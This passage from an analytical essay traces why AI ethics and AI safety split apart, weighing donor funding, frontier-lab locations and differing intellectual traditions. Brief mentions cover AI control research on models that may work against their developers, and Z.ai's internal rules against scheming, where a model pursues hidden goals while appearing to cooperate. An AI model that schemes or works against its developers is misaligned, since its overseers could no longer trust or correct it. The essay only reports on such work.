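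The fields stayed about as far apart after one of the largest donors disappeared, which at face value counts slightly against the funding explanation. It is a poor test, though, because ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed and changed who worked on AI safety far more than any grant did. Most of the papers behind the steep rise Silva found are on interpretability, attacks on models, and training models to behave well. Of the 2,182 papers, only 28 are on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects that worry the donors most. Many of the authors may be ordinary machine learning researchers who have never had an EA grant. In that case, the donors' own community could have moved closer to AI ethics, or further away, without visibly changing the totals.

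The collapse could also have had opposing effects on the split. Researchers who lost their grants had a reason to look for university jobs, where they might have had ethics colleagues. But the scandal gave critics of effective altruism a new argument, and made it more awkward for people in AI ethics to be seen working with people Bankman-Fried had funded.

Even a fall in funding with no other changes at the same time would be weak evidence about how the split began. The Future Fund existed for nine months, and the Alignment Forum, Redwood Research and most of the other institutions were founded before it.

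## American foundations that paid for AI ethics

While effective altruists were paying for AI safety, other rich Americans were paying for AI ethics. In January 2017, the Knight Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and others formed a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI (Omidyar Network, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions*, 2017). Open Philanthropy had started its AI programme only the year before.

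Much of the later money for AI ethics came from progressive US foundations that fund work on justice, rights and democracy, such as Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Open Society. The usual funding explanation for the split omits them. If it included them, the explanation would be that two sets of donors produced the split, each by funding its own side.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Period | Donors |
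|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | $26 million | 2017–2022 | Luminate (Omidyar), Reid Hoffman, Knight, Hewlett |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | $3.7 million | first funding, from 2021 | Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Open Society, Rockefeller |
| Algorithmic Justice League | at least $1.9 million | by July 2023 | Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan, Mozilla |
| Humanity AI | $500 million promised | five years from October 2025 | ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar |

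### The fund at Harvard and MIT

The 2017 fund became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran together. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), consultants who evaluated it for the foundation that managed its money, put the total raised at $26 million. Hoffman and Luminate, an Omidyar organisation, gave $10 million each, Knight gave $5 million and Hewlett $1 million. More than three quarters of the money therefore came from the fortunes that Hoffman made from LinkedIn and Omidyar made from eBay. Silicon Valley wealth was thus funding AI ethics too, even if it pulled AI safety away from the field.

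The Initiative awarded $23.3 million to 39 grantees. Universities received 80% of the money, and Harvard and MIT alone received 62%. The rest went to research institutes, newsrooms, small technology companies and advocacy groups. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, used its grant to campaign against the misuse of face surveillance.

Critics of safety funding complain that donors give to people they already know, and the ethics donors did much the same. The Initiative's managers wanted a "Silicon Valley mindset", meaning quick decisions without an overly formal selection process. They found 29 of the grantees through their own contacts and those of Harvard and MIT. Only seven awards, worth $750,000 or about 3% of the money, came from an open competition. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists the heads of the two university centres that received most of the grants among the fund's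 "principals".

One small grant probably did more to separate the fields than all the rest. Fairness researchers used to meet at FAT ML, an annual workshop attached to the main machine learning conferences. With the Initiative's money, the organisers turned it into the stand-alone conference that is now FAccT. So donors on the ethics side also helped researchers leave a venue they had shared with the rest of machine learning. One organiser told the evaluators that the conference helped make ethics a legitimate subject in technical fields that had not taken it very seriously.

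But Solon Barocas of Cornell said the organisers had also hoped to bridge divides between disciplines, so that computer scientists would meet people they would not otherwise have seen. Because FAccT has peer review, a safety researcher can enter it more easily than an ethics researcher can enter LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

One of the Initiative's stated aims was to build a community, but it did this less successfully than the safety donors. Its managers made no official attempt to bring the grantees together, and even Harvard and MIT stopped collaborating. Some interviewees said a community definitely existed, while one called the wider field "a morass". This fits Roytburg and Miller's finding that ethics authors are more scattered than safety authors. The evaluation is better evidence of these failures than of successes, since 25 of its 30 interviews were with people who had received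 the money, and only eight of 37 grantees answered its survey.

### DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League

A year after she left Google, Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute meant to be independent of technology companies. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* lists Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society as funders. Rockefeller gave DAIR nearly $200,000 the following March, and Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) also reports $300,000 for Black in AI, which works to increase the number of Black AI researchers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) puts DAIR's initial funding at $3.7 million. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI and face recognition, had received at least $1.9 million by then.

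These sums were modest by the standards of the safety field, where the FTX Future Fund gave $5 million to Ought, a single non-profit. Still, the foundations helped Gebru set up her own institution when she could have looked for a job at another company or a university. Open Philanthropy did roughly the same for safety researchers.

Gebru had fallen out with Google before the foundations funded DAIR, and Yudkowsky held his views before Thiel supported him, so neither case shows donors choosing anyone's opinions.

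### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is much larger, at least in pledged money. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the initiative's founders as Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar, Packard and Siegel. Their pledge averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of the total of Coefficient's listed AI grants in 2025.

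That comparison overstates Humanity AI's contribution, because most of the $500 million does not go into a common fund and members make their own grants. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member has to work in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the protection of artists, work, and personal security. A grant to protect illustrators from copying would presumably count, though few people would call it research on AI ethics. Some of the money might also have gone to similar causes without the coalition.

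The common fund has announced a little over $18 million in grants, less than 4% of the total. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first recipients. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, among them AI Now, DAIR, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Partnership on AI, a forum that large technology companies set up in 2016. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The project will start with meetings in public libraries where people discuss how they want AI to be used. None of the recipients works mainly on loss of control over AI.

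The remaining $10 million is for an open competition, which Humanity AI announced in September 2026. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the rules:

- Applicants must be in the United States, and so must the communities they work with.
- The people most affected by the technology must set the goals and lead the work.
- Projects must concern education, work, or the arts and humanities. Democracy and security, the other two areas, are not included.
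- Projects that consist only of research are not eligible.
- Projects that use open models, whose parameters anyone can download, get priority over projects that use closed ones.

Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million. Because the rules exclude pure research, a safety researcher and someone who writes typical FAccT papers would both have almost no chance of getting one. Humanity AI would rather fund organisers than academics. Its director, Beth Goldberg, says in the announcement of the call (2026) that she hopes the projects will show what a better future looks like "with AI or without it".

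Humanity AI does use the language of safety. Its fifth area, security, covers topics from driverless cars to automated loan decisions, much like the broad meaning of "AI safety" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer. Research on whether an AI system would resist being switched off could arguably fit there too, but nothing in the first round of grants suggests that the funders had it in mind.

### What the two groups of donors want

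Both groups worry about companies competing to build AI quickly. Cari Tuna, in Forbes India's *Change agents*, compares AI to nuclear power, where early accidents led to rules that stalled the American industry for decades. She thinks competition pushes AI forward faster than institutions can adapt, and that managing the risks will take coordination between companies and between countries. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, says the stakes are too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders.

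Tuna and Moskovitz pay for research, policy advocacy and lobbying meant to make AI models safer, while Humanity AI's members mostly want the people who live with AI to have more power over it. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the grants as a way for the public to shape the change that AI brings. A grant can advance either goal without advancing the other. For example, a union that wins a say over surveillance at work has done nothing to stop an advanced system from escaping human control. A single donor could easily support both kinds of work, but few seem to.

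The groups also differ in how close they are to AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. DAIR and AI Now exist largely to criticise companies like Anthropic. But Hoffman, one of the two largest donors to the 2017 fund, also invests in AI. He expects AI to give everyone a medical assistant and a tutor, and he now oversees the $1 billion Aphorism Foundation, according to Observer.

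Open Philanthropy answered mainly to one married couple. Humanity AI needs agreement among ten foundations. Several of them (Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Doris Duke) are named after donors who died decades ago, and have professional staff and boards. A group like this probably finds it easier to agree on a principle such as public participation than on a disputed forecast about superintelligence. It may also find it harder to back the same small group of researchers for ten years.

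In the Chronicle's 2023 article, Kay Dervishi divided donors into enthusiasts, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and "skeptics". She put funders of AI ethics, such as Ford and MacArthur, in the second group with funders of AI safety, such as Musk and Open Philanthropy.

### Grantees and donors on both sides

The Electronic Frontier Foundation is the clearest case of an organisation with money from both sides. It appears in Open Philanthropy's 2020 list of AI governance grants, and the Initiative paid it to work on transparency in machine learning. This mix makes sense for a digital rights group that belongs to neither field. The published accounts list no comparable safety donor for AI Now or Data & Society, which the Initiative funded from the start.

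Universities received money from both sides too, but usually for separate centres. Open Philanthropy funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in 2023 Knight announced $30 million for a new institute at Georgetown on ethical technology. At Berkeley, Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the Kavli Foundation promised $1.5 million for a centre on the ethics of science, with AI among its priorities. Working at the same university should make it easier for staff at these centres to collaborate, but their funding gives them no incentive to do so.

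Donors to AI ethics and AI safety overlap more than their grantees do. The Packard Foundation, one of Humanity AI's ten founders, also gave to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund's other donors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jaan Tallinn.

The Hewlett Foundation fits neither group. It put $1 million into the 2017 ethics fund, and in July 2026 it announced $100 million over five years to reduce security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already given exploratory grants to the Hoover Institution at Stanford and to Vanderbilt's national security institute (Hewlett Foundation 2026). The programme covers rules for new technology and the protection of power grids, hospitals and similar systems from AI-enabled attacks. Some of this overlaps with safety researchers' concerns,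 but Hewlett describes its focus as near-term security and has worked on cyber policy for a decade.

### American ethics money in Europe

Private American money supported some of Europe's AI ethics field from early on, although the funding explanation treats that field as publicly funded. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, the fund's first seven grants to outside organisations came to $1.7 million. One went to Access Now, a digital rights group, for work in Brussels on the EU's new data protection law and for case studies in France and Hungary. Others went to organisations in Cambridge, Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro.

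Access Now later told the evaluators that the money had put it at the forefront of European civil society on AI ethics, and that it was the only digital rights organisation in the European Commission's expert group on AI. Tallinn was also a member, so the group that wrote Europe's single label for AI ethics and safety included people connected to private money on both sides of the split.

As with safety grants, this support is easy to miss in the statistics. Etulain and colleagues count six grantees outside the United States, two each in Britain, South America and Asia, and none in continental Europe. They must have counted Access Now as American. The Cambridge grant also appears under "Cambridge in America", the university's American fundraising charity.

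The funding of one group in Brussels doesn't show how much of Europe's ethics field depends on American donors. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from private foundations, so its grantees don't rely only on governments. Measuring the American share for AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaigning groups, would mean adding up the grants in their annual accounts by the donor's country. A small share would barely affect the third claim of the funding explanation, but a large one would make it much weaker, because the people arguing for AI ethics in Europe would be paid by the same kind of donor as their American counterparts.

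Humanity AI will do little to change this, since its open call is only for American organisations, though its members can still fund work abroad themselves. MacArthur also helped to launch Current AI, a global partnership to which governments, technology companies and foundations contributed the first $400 million. MacArthur's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* lists Current AI's priorities as transparency, fairness and global equity. Like the safety programme that Coefficient and the US National Science Foundation funded together, Current AI has a subject close to what its private donors already supported.

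### British foundations

Some private donors in Britain paid for research that covers both AI ethics and AI safety. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that mostly funds universities, paid for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, whose researchers study both the present effects of AI and its long-term future. Jess Whittlestone was working there when she and Carina Prunkl criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term".

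The American ethics fund paid the same centre to bring technical and legal experts together on interpretability, the question of how a system reaches its decisions. The new European data law had made the subject urgent, but safety researchers also want to know what happens inside a model. This is one of the few grants from either side for a problem that both fields share.

The Nuffield Foundation, better known for research on education and welfare, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London to study how data and AI affect people and society. The institute is a weaker example than the Cambridge centre because most of its work would count as AI ethics, even when it is about regulating the most capable models.

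These cases don't fit either version of the funding explanation well. Private British money helped to keep the two sets of concerns in one building, so a private donor can have the effect attributed to governments. This probably worked at Cambridge because Leverhulme gave its money to a university centre with a broad subject. But Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was also part of a university, so belonging to a university was not enough to prevent the separation.

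### One donor bloc or two

The revised claim has one advantage over the original in that it explains how each group of donors could have steered the other toward a different field. Once Hoffman, Omidyar, Ford and MacArthur were paying for AI ethics, effective altruists looking for neglected causes had a good reason to fund safety instead, and 80,000 Hours' advice that ethics was already crowded sounded more plausible. Progressive foundations may have reasoned the same way about safety once Open Philanthropy was spending tens of millions on it, though their announcements don't give this reason.

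The donors were less coordinated than the word "bloc" suggests. Packard gave to both sides, Hewlett moved between them, and the ethics donors' grantees disagreed about the companies. Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it saw no sign that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Six years later Humanity AI gave the Partnership half a million dollars. People have also formed alliances across the divide between ethics and safety. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with the businessman Frank McCourt. Its 50 or so member organisations say they want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". They are allied on policy but may never share a grant or write a paper together.

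A more modest version of the claim is that the United States has so many rich foundations that almost any two groups that disagree can each find a funder. A fairness researcher and a safety researcher who apply to the same European call for proposals have to meet the same criteria. In the United States, each could go to a donor who already agreed with them. This could keep researchers apart even if the donors didn't belong to blocs, didn't intend a split and weren't effective altruists.

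The two sides were still unequal. The Initiative spent, in total, less than half of the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave to one centre at Georgetown. Most of the Initiative's money went to universities, and the evaluation gives little reason to think that it brought large numbers of new people into the subject. The Initiative also paid for fellowships, including Assembly, a Harvard and MIT programme that mixed engineers from industry with regulators and academics. The safety donors' fellowships mostly kept newcomers within one field. If donors on both sides widened the split, the safety donors very likely widened it more.

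## Frontier lab location as a rival explanation

The companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, cluster in the same places as the safety donors. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Safety researchers may have gathered around these companies, in which case donors merely funded researchers who were already there.

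### The case for the labs

Models that labs have trained but not yet released are the closest thing to the systems that safety researchers worry about. Campos and Schiff point out that most AI research happens at a few companies, which have the best models and pay far more than universities can. Someone who wants to learn how to supervise a very capable model therefore has a strong reason to work for a lab, or at least to live near people who do. Ethics researchers mostly lack that reason. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-recognition software that anyone could buy, and someone who studies welfare algorithms needs to be near a welfare office.

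The labs also had reasons to want safety researchers. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), safety research can improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation, and make its products more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Of the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 39% were about improving that kind of feedback. An ethics researcher who concludes that a company shouldn't release a product is less useful to its managers, as Gebru found at Google. The labs could therefore have caused the split by employing safety researchers while quarrelling with ethics researchers.

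Many of the people most worried about advanced AI were also building it. Delaney and colleagues note that the wish to reduce large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of all three companies. Such founders would have hired safety researchers even without philanthropic funding.

Open Philanthropy, the largest safety donor, made a similar argument in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). It explained its $30 million grant partly by saying that frontier AI labs would probably be essential to creating an environment in which people could do good technical safety research, especially if companies became more important relative to universities, which they did.

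### Where safety researchers work

The labs seem to employ a minority of the AI safety field, though one might expect them to employ much of it if safety had grown up around them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a tally on LessWrong, counts 604 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 more working on policy, governance and advocacy. Of the technical staff, it lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90, or 15% of the technical staff.

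The author worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and calls the final numbers intuitive guesses. Some readers thought the labs' numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. If the labs' true numbers are twice as high, they employ 180 of the 694 people, or 26%. The labs' teams are small by any estimate. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guesses that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

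Many of the others still depend on the labs. Britain's AI Security Institute (50 people), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19) specialise in evaluating models, and together they have more technical staff than the four labs. They need the companies' models to do this work, which fits the lab explanation well. However, the institute, the largest employer in the tally, is a government body founded in 2023, so it offers little evidence about how the field began.

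The early history fits the lab explanation less well. MIRI was founded ten years before DeepMind, and the Future of Humanity Institute also predates it. No frontier labs existed then, so neither institute could have settled near one.

The labs play a bigger role when measured by published research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts technical papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, including work on interpretability, oversight and dangerous capabilities.

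| Company | Headquarters | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | London | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | Bay Area | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Hangzhou | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | Bay Area | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
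| Z.ai | Beijing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three companies account for 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. They are also the three whose founders wanted to reduce the risks, so the table may reflect differences between founders more than between cities. xAI is also in the Bay Area, and its founder, Elon Musk, was one of the field's first large donors, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. A lab can therefore be in the Bay Area, with an early safety donor in charge, and still do almost no safety work that outsiders can see.

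The labs probably write only a small part of the safety literature. In 2025 the top three published 38 of the papers on the institute's list, about 3% of the number Silva counted at conferences that year. The institute's list is much more selective than Silva's, so this comparison understates the labs' share, but no plausible adjustment would make them the main authors. The labs also don't publish everything. Some safety methods improve products, and a company may prefer to keep those from its competitors.

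The labs also left gaps. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on how to limit the damage from a model that may be working against its developers. Redwood Research, a non-profit funded largely by philanthropic grants, specialises in that subject, known as AI control. By 2026 AI control was among the topics of Anthropic's own fellowship, so the idea seems to have spread from Redwood to the lab.

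### What the labs pay for outside

Labs support outside researchers mostly with mentors and access to models. Anthropic pays its fellows to work on safety for four months with guidance from its staff, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind mentor people at MATS. Anthropic and OpenAI also give researchers credits to use their models, usually up to about $1,000.

The cash grants are modest. OpenAI promised $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that Britain's AI Security Institute created. The Future of Life Institute lists a DeepMind fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year, though it took that figure from a third-party website. Even at the top of that range, the two total $22.5 million, about 6% of Coefficient's listed grants for 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no research grants or formal mentoring for outside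 safety researchers at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

Outside researchers can also do a lot without living near a lab. Delaney and colleagues observe that interpretability, the subject of 24% of the papers in their review, doesn't require the largest models and suits universities. Anyone can download models from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai and study their internal workings, and DeepSeek even releases copies saved partway through training. Proximity matters more for testing unreleased models, which the leading labs share with only a few partners.

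### How donors and labs are connected

A defender of the funding explanation can accept that the labs mattered and reply that the same donors helped build them. Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, was also DeepMind's first investor. He and Musk were among OpenAI's first donors, the same year Musk made his gift to the Future of Life Institute.

Open Philanthropy gained a say in running OpenAI through its 2017 grant of $30 million, paid in three yearly installments of $10 million. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other member were to oversee the lab's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to achieve more than the money itself. It also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that studied AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

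Safety donors were even more prominent at Anthropic, where the three richest backers of AI safety in 2022 had all invested. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, worth $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, when Anthropic had about 40 employees, and Tallinn invested again.

Influence could have run from donors to labs, from labs to donors, or from a circle of friends and colleagues to both.

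The evidence that donors made the labs possible is mixed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion of the 2017 grant, one participant reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He is surely right, since OpenAI had existed for more than a year when the grant came. Another participant asked a harder question, whether OpenAI without the grant could have impressed Microsoft enough to invest $1 billion before it ran out of cash.

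Donors probably mattered more to Anthropic. Cari Tuna told Forbes India that Moskovitz invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", so ordinary investors may have hesitated. But the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt invested in the same round, and a team that had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, could probably have found other backers.

There is also some evidence that the location of the labs influenced where donors gave. OpenAI made the first approach, asking Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation suggested a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy had decided that it wanted to be close to a leading lab, and thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified.

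More recently, the labs have started to create donors. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over the next twelve months, partly in AI resilience. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the foundation to run the resilience programme. Such money will shape the field, but it came too late to have started the split.

The circle of friends and colleagues seems to me the most convincing of the three. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, later Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy thought that these relationships, and both organisations being in San Francisco, would help them communicate. According to Campos and Schiff, Amodei and Christiano both attended the dinner where the founding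 of OpenAI was discussed, and each led its safety team for a time.

Asking whether the labs or the donors came first is therefore slightly misleading, because the same few dozen people advised the donors and worked at the labs, and some of them lived together. They held their views before the large grants arrived. Most ethics researchers did not know them and so were unlikely to hear about the jobs or the grants. This favours a weaker version of the funding explanation, in which money helped an existing group grow quickly.

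### France and Mistral

Places with frontier labs but few safety donors could help separate the effect of the labs from that of the donors. If labs attract or produce safety researchers wherever they are, a safety community should have formed in those places too.

France has Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023. It came last of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, scoring 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute found that Mistral had no safety framework and no published strategy for controlling very advanced AI. Its reviewers said that Mistral's leaders play down and sometimes dismiss extreme risks, and recommended that the company engage with those risks. France has a few small, recent safety non-profits, but there is no sign that they grew out of Mistral.

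This counts against the simplest lab explanation, because building large models evidently did not make Mistral's leaders worry about losing control of them. The evidence is weak, though. Mistral is one young company, and it did not answer the institute's survey, so its grades depend on what it has made public. The institute also leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which a company selling to businesses might well consider its main safety problem. And French researchers who want to work on the most capable models can go to DeepMind in London, a train ride away, so there might be few safety researchers in Paris even if the lab explanation is right.

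### China's labs and safety groups

China is a better test, since it has several strong developers and its researchers cannot move to London as easily. None of the well-known organisations that American and British safety donors support is Chinese. From 2023 to May 2026, Alibaba Cloud published four safety papers, while DeepSeek and Z.ai published none. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− and DeepSeek an F. They thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

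However, papers may be a poor guide to what Chinese companies do. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control, which it has not published because the field is changing so fast. It also said that it keeps records of its staff's use of its models for at least 30 days and checks them for unexpected behaviour by the AI. According to the company, its risk rules for internal use cover scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. This is a typical worry of American safety researchers, and Z.ai apparently took it up without money from their donors.

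A distinct safety community seems to have formed in China, mostly outside the companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists a group of about ten at Peking University under Yaodong Yang, and four Chinese organisations that work on policy and governance: Concordia AI (8 people), the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence (12), the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (10). Together they account for 45 of the roughly 1,100 people counted, or 4%. The oldest, Concordia, dates from 2020, so Chinese researchers could have taken many of their ideas from the English-speaking field. The count very likely misses other Chinese groups, because it relied partly on LinkedIn, which few people in China use.

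Whether this community is separate from AI ethics matters more here than its size, and the only evidence on that is anecdotal. Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a laboratory on "Safe AI and Superalignment", a name that closely matches MIRI's concerns. He has also served on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics. Few prominent people in Berkeley or London have held equivalent posts in both fields. But he is one person, and the institute chose him as a reviewer because he works on AI safety. Most Chinese researchers in either field may have as little to do with the other as their American colleagues do.

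## Anglophone ideas and politics as a rival explanation

Another explanation of the split starts with ideas, because some people had to be worried about advanced AI or biased software before donors could fund them or labs could hire them. On this view, AI ethics and AI safety inherited different beliefs about what harm is and how to prove it, so they would have clashed even without grants. Most of the writing behind both fields is in English, and much of it comes from American and British universities, which could explain why the split is easiest to see there.

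### The ideas behind AI safety

The movement behind much of AI safety took its moral philosophy from utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most welfare overall. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, argued in the 1970s that a child dying in another country matters as much as one dying nearby. Philosophers at Oxford later applied similar reasoning to people who will live far in the future. If 100 trillion people could still be born, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives on average. The 100 trillion is illustrative, but almost any large number makes preventing extinction look more important than anything else.

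The fear that AI in particular might cause extinction came from the transhumanist mailing lists and from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Campos and Schiff describe two beliefs that the institutes shared. The first was that giving a very capable AI system human values is an extremely hard technical problem. The second was that AI would at some point start to improve very quickly, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it went from playing Go poorly to playing better than the world champions after a few dozen hours of training. Someone who accepts both will want to solve the problem before anyone builds the system, because there may be no time to fix mistakes afterwards.

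LessWrong added a style of argument. Its regular readers share a set of essays by Yudkowsky called "The Sequences", value openness to inconvenient truths, and like to settle moral questions by calculation. The site and the essays were free to read online long before the large grants.

### The ideas behind AI ethics

Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies. Critical theorists ask whose interests a society's institutions and ideas serve. Scholars of science and technology studies examine how social conditions shape technology and who counts as an expert. People with this training tend to distrust anyone who claims to speak for all of humanity.

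American civil-rights law gave the field a more practical idea, that discrimination can be shown without proving intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could break the law with a hiring requirement that looked neutral but kept out far more Black applicants, unless the requirement was related to the job. Under later federal guidelines, officials would generally treat a gap in hiring rates as evidence of discrimination if one group's rate was less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer who hired 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants would fall below that threshold, because 30 is 60% of 50. Researchers can run the same comparison on software without knowing how it works or what its designers wanted. Buolamwini and Gebru made a similar comparison of error rates in face classification.

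This way of thinking about discrimination isn't only American, though. The European Union has banned indirect racial discrimination since 2000, so European researchers had their own legal reason to study biased software.

### Harm and evidence

Suppose a hospital uses software that refers too few Black patients for extra care. An AI ethics researcher can point to victims, records and a company that should answer for the damage. Bristow and colleagues describe the field's values as egalitarian or prioritarian (prioritarians give extra weight to the worst-off), and by those values the harm is worse because it falls on people who were already badly off. A utilitarian would also call this a harm, but would add it to all the others and compare the total with the harm of extinction.

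The fields probably disagree more about evidence than about values. Nobody can audit a loss of control that hasn't happened, and one on the scale that some safety researchers fear would leave no one to study it. Safety researchers therefore rely on arguments, forecasts and experiments on models. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics in AI ethics complain that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. Safety researchers answer that working only on present harms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, and that the critics dismiss the danger without a sound argument.

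The difference is visible in what the two fields publish. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates from a model's output. Harm to people or society is mentioned in 78% of ethics papers and 11% of safety papers, though Silva's definitions explain part of that gap. Those definitions are harder to blame for another result, that only three of 254 papers focusing on race describe racial harm as a matter of safety, because the researchers chose their own words.

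Silva also points out that most frontier developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review a system that might discriminate unlawfully on a large scale.

The fields also disagree about responsibility. Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype in which ethics researchers think developers have a lot of choice about what they build and should answer for it, while safety researchers think competition between companies and countries takes much of that choice away. An ethics researcher could easily hear the safety view as an excuse for the companies, and a safety researcher could find the ethics view naive.

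These are good reasons to expect arguments but weaker reasons to expect separate fields, because effective altruists took the same philosophy into global health without creating a separate field there. Taillandier and colleagues describe effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, such as leprosy and dengue fever. Specialists used the word "neglected" to set these diseases apart from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but effective altruists redefined it so that malaria counted too. They were also outsiders, and one admitted that the main advocates for their causes had no academic or professional background in those subjects. Yet they mostly paid for existing measures, such as bed nets and deworming pills.

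Effective altruists had little choice but to join the existing field of global health, because it was already so large. In the forum discussion *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one participant estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. Another wrote that global health and animal welfare existed before effective altruism, while AI safety "grew up inside EA". Unusual ideas evidently led to a separate field only where there was no established field to join.

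### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have proposed the most ambitious version of the explanation based on ideas. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that people will settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong.

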